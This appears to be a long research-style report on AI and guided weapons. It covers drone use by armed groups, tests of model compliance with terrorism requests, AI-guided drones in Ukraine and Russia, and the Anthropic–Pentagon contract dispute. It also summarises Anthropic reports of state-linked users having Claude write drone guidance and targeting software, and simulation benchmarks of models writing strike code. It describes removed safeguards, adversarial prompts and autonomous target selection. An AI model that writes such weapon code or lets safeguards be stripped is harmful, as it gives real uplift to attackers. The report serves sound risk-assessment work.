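Two of the 27 models, whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which raised the average slightly. If every model answered the same number of prompts, these two produced about 7% of the answers, so most of the usable help came from models with their safeguards in place. The best results came from Claude and from Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi.

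In October the organisation reported on a larger test of more than 130 models. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, three in five failed, meaning they scored below 90 out of 100 or gave at least one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Some of the test's hundreds of requests began, "I am a terrorist and I intend to cause mass harm."

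That standard is demanding but reasonable, because an attacker might need only one good answer. But October's "three in five" is therefore a share of models, while July's "a third" is a share of answers. A model that refused every request but one could still fail in October, so the two results are not evidence that models became less safe over the summer.

Anadolu's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*, a Turkish report based on the CBS story, applies the three-in-five figure only to models with their safeguards removed, while CBS applies it to all the models tested. Anadolu adds that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scored 97 in its original form and about 3 after its safeguards were removed.

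### How armed groups got their drones

Armed groups were using drones in combat well before chatbots existed. Some bought and modified consumer models, and others relied on a state sponsor.

The Islamic State is the best-known buyer of commercial drones among these groups. The Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security (JISS, 2025) describes the group using them for reconnaissance and bombing in Syria and Iraq. Business Standard, covering a United Nations report, says the group formed a drone unit called the "Unmanned Aircraft of the Mujahedeen". Human pilots flew these aircraft over a radio link and released small bombs by eye. The same UN report includes a claim that the group tested self-driving cars in Syria in 2016. If true, this would be an early case of automatic steering, but the claim is second-hand, and a remote-controlled car is far easier to build than a self-driving one.

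Hezbollah and the Houthis acquired guided weapons with Iran's help, long before commercial AI could write useful flight code. Hezbollah flew a drone into Israeli airspace as early as 2004, and the Houthis followed about a decade later with attack drones based on Iranian designs. Many of these aircraft use satellite navigation to fly to coordinates entered before launch. Both groups also have missiles that home in on a target. Having guided weapons is therefore weak evidence that a group has used a chatbot.

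Jihadists in West Africa have mostly followed the Islamic State's example. The Institute for Security Studies' *Lake Chad Basin insurgents raise the stakes with weaponised drones* dates the region's first known use of drones in direct combat by a terrorist group to December 24, 2024. That day, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) sent four drones carrying locally made grenades against a Nigerian base at Wajiroko and injured at least five soldiers. Two more such attacks followed, in Damaturu and Abadam.

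Farther west, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM has used drones in Mali and Burkina Faso. Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa* cites an analyst from the conflict monitor ACLED, who said most of JNIM's drone attacks had targeted soldiers and allied militias, though some had hit civilians, including in markets. He knew of only one ISWAP drone attack that had hit civilians, in northern Cameroon in June 2025.

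Nothing published about the Wajiroko attack suggests that AI flew the drones, although it may have contributed to the grenades or the planning. The attack came while foreign trainers were teaching ISWAP to use AI, but the group could have carried it out without a chatbot. Attacking with four drones carrying grenades requires only buying the drones, a workshop to arm them and people who can fly them. Class FM also quotes an observer who says foreign fighters trained the region's jihadists to adopt new methods, including turning off-the-shelf drones into weapons.

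Several other groups have well-known drone programmes:

- Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on Israeli observation and weapons posts during its attack of October 7, 2023.
- Armed groups fighting Myanmar's military government have converted commercial and agricultural drones into bombers since the 2021 coup.
- Sudan's Rapid Support Forces have used long-range drones, and the Sudanese army blamed them for strikes on Port Sudan in May 2025.
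- Mexican cartels have dropped explosives from consumer drones on rivals, soldiers and villages.

Claims that any of these four groups uses AI to guide drones are still only forecasts or rumours. There is no well-documented public case of any of them, or of the Islamic State, Hezbollah, the Houthis or JNIM, fielding a drone that a trained vision model steers to its target.

Rumours of this kind start easily because "AI drone" can describe an ordinary consumer drone. Many consumer drones can follow a person or a car by camera, a feature their makers sell for filming. A fighter who switches this feature on is using commercial AI in a loose sense, but has not built a guided weapon.

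The lack of a confirmed case is also only moderate evidence that none exists. From the ground, a drone that steers itself in the last few hundred metres looks much like one with a skilled pilot. Investigators would usually need to recover the drone's computer to tell the difference, and the explosion tends to destroy it. This difficulty matters most for Hezbollah and the Houthis, which could receive such equipment from Iran without developing it themselves, and less for groups whose drones drop grenades and return, because opponents can capture those drones intact.

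### Forecasts of AI-guided drone attacks

Warnings about armed groups using AI go well beyond the evidence. Broekaret and Clarke note that analysts have been writing about possible misuse by non-state groups since at least 2018. JISS lists drone swarms and AI-enabled targeting as a growing risk, and the UN report covered by Business Standard also warns of swarms. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, which is considerably harder to achieve than flying several drones with a pilot for each. Four aircraft took part in the coordinated attack at Wajiroko, but that does not make them a swarm.

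CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It predicts that terrorists will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and freely available tools, and benefit as AI spreads into everyday software. The Boko Haram interviews support this fairly well. The factions used popular chatbots to get somewhat better at things they already did, and no interviewee described an entirely new kind of weapon.

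Sceptics point out that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. *Guardrails Under Test* accepts most of their reasoning but draws a more worrying conclusion, because a downloaded model without safeguards fits that description and has the added attraction that no provider is watching. This argument is good for chatbots but weaker for guided drones, where a group still has to get the software working on a real aircraft, and a grenade dropped by a human pilot is cheaper and simpler.

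But a group does not have to write the software itself. JISS cites reports that some groups already acquire military-grade drones through smuggling. If armies and their suppliers mass-produce drones with terminal guidance, an insurgent group could capture, buy or receive one with the AI already installed.

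## How do armies and their suppliers use commercial AI to guide weapons?

Ukraine and Russia both mass-produce attack drones that can finish their flight without a pilot, and much of the technology has civilian origins. Yaroslav Azhnyuk runs two of Ukraine's leading suppliers, and his cameras now help drones find tanks. He used to sell cameras that let people watch their pets and toss them treats, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

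### From pilot to onboard vision in Ukraine

NPR watched a test of one of Azhnyuk's drones, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot flew it with a control stick and selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road as the target. A red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on. The pilot let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

The onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres. It runs a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Azhnyuk says this is very different from the AI in the data centres that power Claude, and compares his drones to calculators.

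Ukrainian developers often start with free software. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes them adapting open-source vision models and training small ones that run on cheap chips. They sell the result as a module that fits many kinds of drone. The state supplies much of the training data. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, one government platform offers companies 5 million labelled battlefield frames. Good footage is probably harder for a newcomer to get than the free models or cheap chips.

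According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one for every 200 of the nearly two million drones it built that year. No comparable figure for 2026 seems to be public. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the country's forces use more than 70 different systems with AI and computer vision, and that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants every frontline drone to have these capabilities, which implies that many still lack them.

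The best evidence of scale is for one model, the Hornet, which flies more than 200 kilometres and has an AI-enabled optical system for finding and following targets. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) reported in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. That is as many as it ordered of all AI-enhanced drone types in 2024. However, the figure comes from an unnamed defence source and counts drones used, not targets hit.

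*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI targeting first spread widely in 2025, on short-range first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through the drone's own camera. Longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026 and began hitting Russian supply convoys that spring. An FPV drone with Azhnyuk's guidance module costs $448, only slightly more than an ordinary one, according to *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media.

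Many Ukrainian units avoid jamming with a simpler method than AI, a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable and so has no radio link to jam. Such drones make up 70% of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Axe therefore gives AI too much credit in saying it has largely solved the problem of jamming. But a cable adds weight and limits the drone's range, so AI has a clearer advantage on long flights like the Hornet's.

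### Hit rates and failures

According to CSIS, drones succeed 10 to 20% of the time without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% of the time with it. CSIS also says crews can often achieve with one or two drones what used to take eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since at a success rate of one in eight, each success takes eight attempts on average.

The study draws on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting high success rates. "Success" is also loosely defined, because Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point on the target. Still, the drones could be worth the money even if the true improvement were much smaller. At a 40% success rate, a crew would need two or three drones per target on average, and each costs only a little more than the drone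 it replaces.

The failures are less well documented. CSIS mentions sensors that malfunction in harsh weather and software that struggles with fast-moving or camouflaged targets. Developers have to keep retraining their models as the enemy changes its disguises. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says one of its systems detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in drone video. That system analyses video feeds and does not steer drones, but software on a drone's small onboard computer is unlikely to detect more.

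Results have improved quickly, so older assessments are a poor guide. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that the Russian and Ukrainian armies were having difficulty developing and using AI-guided drones. A year later, the technology was also bringing down aircraft. A New York Times report that JL (2026) reposted says Ukrainian interceptor drones had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November on Shahed-type drones, the long-range attack drones Russia sends against Ukraine.

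The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. The KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) likewise describes military AI as "still mainly human-in-the-loop". A National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls the current stage "task-level autonomy", in which software handles tasks such as tracking and the final approach.

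These statements describe how Ukraine uses its drones, but some of the drones may be able to do more. Rozouvan says the Hornet's optical system is for the "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". If that is accurate, the operator's role depends on orders and software settings, which an army under pressure could change.

### Russia's route from garages to state production

Russia's most widely used AI-guided drones originated outside its big state contractors. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* traces one of them, the Molniya, to civilian engineers and volunteers working in garages. It was first reported in combat in May 2024. After it proved useful, the government paid to expand production, and a company called Sudoplatov took over manufacturing.

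The Molniya drone has basic terminal guidance. After the operator locks onto a target, the onboard software follows the moving shape in the camera image and keeps steering towards it even if the radio link fails. The software does not classify what it is following, so the operator has to tell an army truck from a civilian one before the link fails.

The Molniya drone's main advantage is its price. The first version reportedly cost about $300, compared with an estimated $50,000 for the Lancet, an established Russian attack drone. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the second version and 400 Lancets. According to CSIS, every mass-produced Molniya now includes some AI.

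The older approach fared poorly at Kronshtadt, a private company that relied on government contracts. It had been promoting AI-controlled drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no public evidence that it ever fielded one, and Ukrainian soldiers could not confirm seeing one. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, sells to both civilian and military customers. Its civilian software, IRRA, analyses drone video to spot faults in energy infrastructure, fire hotspots or the edges of a flood. A Lancet operator told an interviewer about an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. CSIS infers that the two are the same software. That is a reasonable guess, but a similar name is weak evidence, and inspection software would need considerable changes before it could guide a diving drone. Ukrainian specialists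 doubted that software had steered the final approach in one much-publicised Lancet strike on a naval drone, because the flight path looked to them like a human pilot's.

### The V2U and the parts inside it

The V2U is the strongest candidate for a Russian drone that chooses its own targets. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system, mainly because the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external link. They had a computer powerful enough to search for targets by camera. V2Us intercepted that June and July had contained modems for the mobile phone network, through which an operator could have reached them.

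This is good evidence that nobody was steering the later drones, but weaker evidence about how they chose what to hit, since someone might have picked the targets before launch. CSIS also cites a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a group decision by the drones, but drones recovered in the following weeks still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. CSIS is more cautious about how V2Us fly in formation. It says they may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but that this "cannot be confirmed with certainty".

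If the later V2Us do select their own targets, they meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon, unlike Molniya and Azhnyuk's drones. Nobody can call off these V2Us without a communications link to them.

Most of the important electronics in the V2U are ordinary commercial products. It reportedly runs a version of YOLO, a widely used family of object-recognition models, on a computing module from the US company Nvidia. Across Russian unmanned systems, CSIS counted 705 recovered components that support AI, such as processors, memory and sensors. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, including 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. Less than 9% came from Chinese companies. These figures show whose designs Russia depends on, but not who sold it the parts. Sanctions and export controls have evidently not kept them out.

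Russian developers also build government and military applications on larger open-weight models, including Llama from the US company Meta, Mistral from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. CSIS describes this as a deliberate choice to apply existing models instead of competing to build the most advanced ones. Using open-weight models also spares Russia from depending on a foreign provider that could close its account.

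### State-linked projects that used Claude

Some weapons developers still made the effort to get access to a hosted model. Anthropic's September 2026 report, the source for the Yemen case, describes four other projects that related to guidance or targeting and had at least a possible link to a state.

| Project | Purpose | Furthest stage Anthropic reports | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian drone swarm (GTG-27005) | Attack drones that select targets and steer themselves | Code running on real circuit boards, plus simulation | Freelancers who claimed state funding |
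| Chinese air-defence suppression (GTG-17002) | Ranking radars and missile sites to jam or attack | Twelfth version of a planning and simulation program | A researcher linked to a Chinese military academy |
| Chinese anti-torpedo system (GTG-17001) | Aiming and timing a weapon against torpedoes | Specification, proposal and pieces of software | Someone associated with a defence manufacturer |
| Iran-linked naval reconnaissance (GTG-30005) | Identifying and tracking US warships | Targeting handbooks compiled from public data | A user who also wrote software for Iranian state systems |

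The Russian swarm most resembles the Yemeni rocket, because Claude helped write software that would steer a weapon. The freelancers began in mid-May 2026 and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build terminal guidance, coordination between drones, and software to locate enemy drone pilots. They intended a small onboard language model to choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. They trained a separate vision model on combat footage from the internet, with categories for "enemy" and "friendly".

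According to Anthropic, the design let the onboard software select targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. That goes well beyond what Ukraine's ministry says it allows. The freelancers had loaded code onto development boards, but Anthropic does not report that a drone ever flew with it. Its report covers activity up to August, so the project lasted three and a half months at most.

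The state's role is uncertain. The team said it had money from Russia's defence ministry and two state technology funds, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic believes the team is a small group of freelancers with ties to a regional university who do both civilian and military work. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to them were used only for ordinary freelance work, so a provider looking at any of those eight would have seen nothing wrong.

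The air-defence program was closer to complete, although it did not guide weapons. Its roughly 16 modules estimated what an opponent's radars could detect, ranked which sites to suppress first, and assigned jamming aircraft to them over several days. Partway through the work, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. The change makes a purely academic purpose hard to believe, especially as account data linked the user to the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences, but a simulator's default setting is not a war plan. The user had also connected the program to a model on an internal network, which Anthropic's ban could not affect.

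Most of the anti-torpedo work was paperwork. Claude drafted a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, apparently for China's navy, and the user revised it after having Claude play a hostile reviewer. Claude also wrote pieces of the fire-control software, which controls when and where the weapon responds. The clearest benefit was speed, since a defence manufacturer presumably has people who could write a proposal more slowly.

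In the Iran-linked case, which concerned targeting, the user had Claude help build a tool that collected public information on US naval forces, such as ship and aircraft transponder identifiers and websites that exposed naval movements. The tool also took names of US personnel from the captions of military photographs. Anthropic does not say that anyone used the resulting handbooks in an attack. The handbooks would be more useful for learning which ships and people matter than for hitting a ship at sea, because its published position may be hours old.

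### Licensed military use and the Pentagon dispute

The US military did not need to disguise itself to use Claude, because it was a paying customer. It began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That phrase could cover anything from summarising reports to proposing targets. The military said humans made the final decisions in the Iran conflict, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, but "advanced AI tools" could mean many products besides Claude.

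There is little public evidence of how commercial models entered US targeting, and none of it shows Claude steering a weapon. A large hosted model would be badly suited to steering, which needs split-second corrections on board the weapon. It would more plausibly be used earlier in the kill chain, to read large amounts of intelligence and help analysts find and identify targets.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the appeals court's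 opinion.

In response, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

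The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons operating without human involvement, Fox News reports. On this view, the dispute was about who sets the limits. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that sides with the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical software reserving control over lawful military uses because, he argues, commanders then cannot be certain what the software will do for them.

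That concern is serious, because a military that plans around a tool needs to know it will work when needed, and the provider of a hosted model keeps an unusual degree of control over it. But if the Pentagon wanted neither use, the two prohibitions would have barely constrained it. They would also have protected against a change of policy. The government can rewrite some of the rules that determine what counts as "lawful", and the White House ordered a review of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in 2026.

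The courts have disagreed, in cases that concern separate legal powers. On August 27, a federal judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one version of the designation, writing of the government's evidence, "The record is slim." On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other version by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. According to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job.

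At the hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao, the other judge in the majority, called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both points are fair, but they also support Anthropic's position, because a model's unpredictability is a good reason to keep it from choosing whom to kill.

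Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would take the case, citing its reversal of three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

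An AI company that restricts military use by contract risks losing more than the contract, unless the full court reverses the ruling. The Pentagon's reasoning is also an argument for using open-weight models in sensitive work, since their developers cannot withdraw them.

### How techniques spread

In Russia, ideas tend to pass from volunteers to the state. Besides the Molniya, CSIS describes Project Archangel, a group that an entrepreneur founded in 2022. It later opened drone schools in about 20 cities and trained thousands of people, some of them civilians preparing to enlist. In August 2025, it agreed to help the arms maker Kalashnikov pick independent developers' drones for mass production, so a hobbyist's design can now reach a factory without passing through a state laboratory.

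States also steal from each other's suppliers. The Russian espionage group that took a drone vision kit linked to Ukraine learned how the product worked, who supplied its parts and what the maker had not yet announced. Anthropic says the group also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. Ukrainian companies encrypt the software on their drones because, according to CSIS, an adversary can copy hardware within weeks. Encryption protects the software if a drone crashes behind enemy lines, but it may do little to protect files on a developer's computer.

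The Russian freelancers and the Yemeni cell show that a technique can also appear in two places without anyone passing it on. Both used Claude Code, a commercial tool, to write guidance software for a cheap onboard computer, and both tested their work in simulation. The Yemeni cell also had a free autopilot that anyone can download. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the two groups had any contact, so investigators who trace weapons through shipments and suppliers may find nothing that connects them.

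None of these cases shows AI guidance passing from an army to an insurgent group. This would most likely happen through the finished drones, since both armies launch thousands of them and some land intact enough for the other side to study. Extracting the software from a recovered drone takes skill, but CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

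## How much does AI help someone who is trying to build a guided weapon?

A finished drone that a group captures comes with guidance software, but a group that builds its own weapon has to write that software or adapt somebody else's. AI may let the group do this faster, better, or for the first time. Researchers call this gain over what the group could do without AI "uplift".

Anthropic assesses uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. The Chinese user who drafted an anti-torpedo proposal with Claude mostly gained speed, while a workshop that got its first working guidance code would gain depth. Depth matters more for security because it increases the number of groups that can build a guided weapon.

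### The missing comparison

Nobody can watch the same group attempt the same project with and without AI. In the Yemen case, Anthropic could see what the cell asked for and what Claude supplied, but not what the members would have done without Claude. They might have given up on guidance, hired a programmer, switched to another company's model, or spent an extra year on the free autopilot they were already adapting. The conversations would look the same in every case, but the difference Claude made would range from almost nothing to most of the guidance software.

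Anyone who reads the conversations can make an informed guess about how much the AI helped. In a biology case from the same report, Anthropic judged that its models had given a bird flu researcher mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, which was consistent with the limited abilities of the older models involved.

A randomised trial can measure how much AI helps. Researchers give some participants an AI model and others only the internet, set them all the same task, and compare the results. The best-known trials of dangerous skills are in biology, and their results depend heavily on the task.

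OpenAI tested 100 participants and found that its GPT-4 model gave at most a mild improvement, too small to distinguish from chance, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with AI and some without. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives a p-value of 0.64 for the difference between their plans, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly two times in three. But a trial with 15 teams could easily miss a moderate effect, and RAND used models from the summer of 2023. By contrast, a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on computers found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet.

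Laboratory work seems harder to improve with AI. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether novices could use such a model to do laboratory tasks they otherwise couldn't. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a researcher's account of a trial that tested this. Access to AI did not significantly improve novices' success.

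These results suggest that AI could help a great deal with writing guidance code, which is computer work. Getting a real rocket to follow the intended path is closer to laboratory work. The comparison with biology is loose, though, because the biology trials mostly tested novices, while the people in Anthropic's weapons cases already had expertise in their hardware.

No equivalent trial for guided weapons seems to be public. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. Participants in Anthropic's trial, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The count seems to omit older work such as OpenAI's, but it suggests that these trials are rare and tend to focus on biological weapons.

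Trials are also hard to run well. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners and found methodological problems throughout the life of a study. METR points out that in-depth studies often don't fit companies' model release schedules, so the results may describe a model that users have already abandoned. Researchers also lack agreed criteria for what counts as meaningful uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* proposes some, but only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios where the goal is 100 or more casualties, so help with a guided rocket would not count, however effective it was.

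### A simulated drone and a parked car

The most detailed evidence on guidance software is a simulation study that Anthropic published in September 2026, on the same day as its account of the Yemeni cell. Each AI model wrote and revised flight code for a simulated quadcopter without internet access or human help. Conditions varied randomly between launches so that a model could not memorise one scenario, but every model faced the same set of scenarios.

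The strike task reproduced terminal guidance. Each launch began with the drone in the air, 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle on a road. Anthropic marked the vehicle in the first camera image, as a human pilot would, and the model's code then had to guide the drone to it. Each model had five trials of 12 launches in each setting, for a total of 60 launches per setting.

On the easiest setting, a parked car in a conspicuous colour, Opus 5 hit the target in 48 of 60 launches (80%). Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hit it in nine (15%), and Sonnet 5, the weakest of the Claude models tested, hit it in three (5%).

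When the car was moving at road speed, Opus 5's hit rate fell to 47%, Kimi K3 hit about once in 60 launches, and Sonnet 5 never hit. With roadside clutter and changes of speed, Opus 5's rate fell to 30%. When the vehicle was a drab colour, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8% of launches. None of the models could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys.

Over all nine settings, or 540 launches per model, the hit rate was 20% for Opus 5 (about 108 hits), 13% for Mythos Preview, 10% for Mythos 5, 1.6% for Kimi K3 (about nine hits) and 0.7% for Sonnet 5 (about four hits). Almost all of Kimi K3's hits were on the parked, conspicuous car.

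The 20% figure depends on how many hard settings Anthropic chose to include, so it doesn't measure the chance that a drone running Opus 5's code would hit its target. The easiest setting alone accounts for 48 of the 108 hits. The figure also includes a model's early attempts, which missed while the code was still unfinished. A weapons maker would keep the last working version and discard the rest, so for a given setting the strike rate may understate how good the finished code was.

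The small differences between models deserve little weight. Kimi K3 had nine hits and Sonnet 5 had three, but the 60 launches came from only five trials, and launches within a trial share much of their code, so one good trial could account for the whole difference. The gap between either model and Opus 5 is far too large to explain that way.

### Dropping a payload and flying without GPS

In the second task, the drone had to find a target, fly over it and release three simulated payloads. A flight counted as successful if its median miss was within five metres. The models' results were closer together than in the first task, and the open-weight model did much better than it had before. The table compares the two tasks.

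| Task and setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike: parked, conspicuous car | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Strike: car at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Strike: all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Payload: stationary, marked target | nearly all | 92% | nearly all | 83% | 92% |
| Payload: target moving at 3 metres per second | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | missed most |
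| Payload: camouflaged, zigzagging car | 44% | 53% | 30% | almost none | almost none |
| Payload: weaving target in gusting wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | almost none | almost none |

Kimi K3 succeeded 53% of the time against a target moving at a slow jog, which is probably the most worrying open-weight result in the study. Wind makes the task much harder. Only Opus 5 succeeded with any regularity against a weaving target in gusts, and its median miss there was 3.9 metres, not far inside the five-metre limit.

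The third task was to fly through a series of points and stop at a destination, with a GPS signal that might fail or give false readings. Each model had 12 flights to develop its code and was then scored on five flights it had not seen. This task is therefore a better test of finished software than the strike task, where every attempt counted toward the score.

With a clean GPS signal, every model except Sonnet 5 typically stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 usually finished 15 to 20 metres away and got about a third of its flights within five metres. The two Mythos models finished just under 30 metres away, while Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 missed by well over 100 metres. All the models did poorly when a false signal drifted slowly away from the true position, and none succeeded on the hardest route.

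These scores show what the models can do, but how much a model helps a group also depends on what the group could already do. Many civilian drones can fly between set points with a good GPS signal, so a model that writes code for this adds almost nothing. The Islamic State's pilots did not need AI to drop bombs from consumer drones. Automatic guidance is most useful against moving targets and under jamming, where the models scored lower.

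### Is the simulation too easy or too hard?

Anthropic calls the results "a floor rather than a ceiling", and there are good reasons to agree. An engineer using a model could look things up, start from existing software, and notice mistakes that the model kept repeating. The Yemeni cell, which used a free autopilot and directed several Claude instances, did at least some of this. Anthropic also thinks a human partner with web access and real-world tests could correct most of the mistakes that held back the weaker models. If so, a skilled group using Kimi K3 might do considerably better than Kimi K3 alone.

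Performance on a real weapon could still be worse than in the simulation. The simulated images were much simpler than those from a real camera, the drone itself worked, and the model received clear records of what happened after each launch. After a real test, engineers may have only a crater and a damaged memory chip to examine, and several possible explanations for what happened. Anthropic acknowledges that nothing substitutes for testing in hardware. It also says its simulation may make some vehicles harder to see than they would be in life, so the simplifications don't all favour the models.

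A quadcopter is also much slower than a rocket and tolerates more error, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a model could write software for the ballistic missile or hypersonic glide vehicle that the Yemeni cell had in mind.

The flight tests had no human baseline, which is a more serious problem for judging uplift. Anthropic did not ask a drone engineer, or a competent programmer new to drones, to attempt the same tasks with the same number of launches. If such a programmer could hit the parked car on 70% of launches without AI, Opus 5's 80% would be a modest gain in skill, although the model might still save weeks of work. If the programmer managed only 5%, the model would be supplying skill that the programmer lacked. Anthropic states that it did not measure uplift directly.

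The study's targeting tests include a rough comparison with humans. In the photo test, Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres, which Anthropic compared with the 151 kilometres that top players achieved in GeoGuessr, a game of locating street scenes. The players saw different pictures and could look around, while the models had one still image. Neither had the tools a real investigator would use, such as reverse image search, so the comparison doesn't measure how much faster or better an analyst would work with a model.

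Another test used a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users in a 2010 dataset. The models' median error in locating a user's home ranged from 20 kilometres for Mythos Preview to 31 for Sonnet 5, with Kimi K3 at 26. For 135 users, or 8%, at least one of the six models reliably located the home to within a kilometre. Most of these users had mentioned a revealing detail, such as a university dormitory or a street name, and Anthropic attributed 23 of the 135 results mostly to luck. Kimi K3 was much closer to the best Claude models here than in the strike task. A group that runs its own model instead of using Claude may therefore be only slightly worse at investigating people, but much worse at steering a drone.

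### Other tests, and newer models

Anthropic designed, ran and scored the September tests, and no one outside the company seems to have repeated them. Other work on drone software supports a similar conclusion, though most of it involves civilian tasks.

The closest test of this question is Drone-Bench, created by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports the results, but Andon Labs ran the tests without giving Anthropic access to the benchmark. Andon Labs had 15 models from three developers write software that would let a drone find and follow a person through an office. The job had five parts, including mapping the rooms and planning a path. Andon Labs compared the models' work with that of AI specialists who were not full-time roboticists and who also used coding agents.

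Newer models generally got further. In its best results over ten runs, Claude Fable 5, the top performer, passed the baseline in four of the five parts but reached only about 47% of it in map-making. On average, it reached the baseline in only three parts, and average performance trailed the best by about six months. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts mainly helps people who can tell which attempt succeeded.

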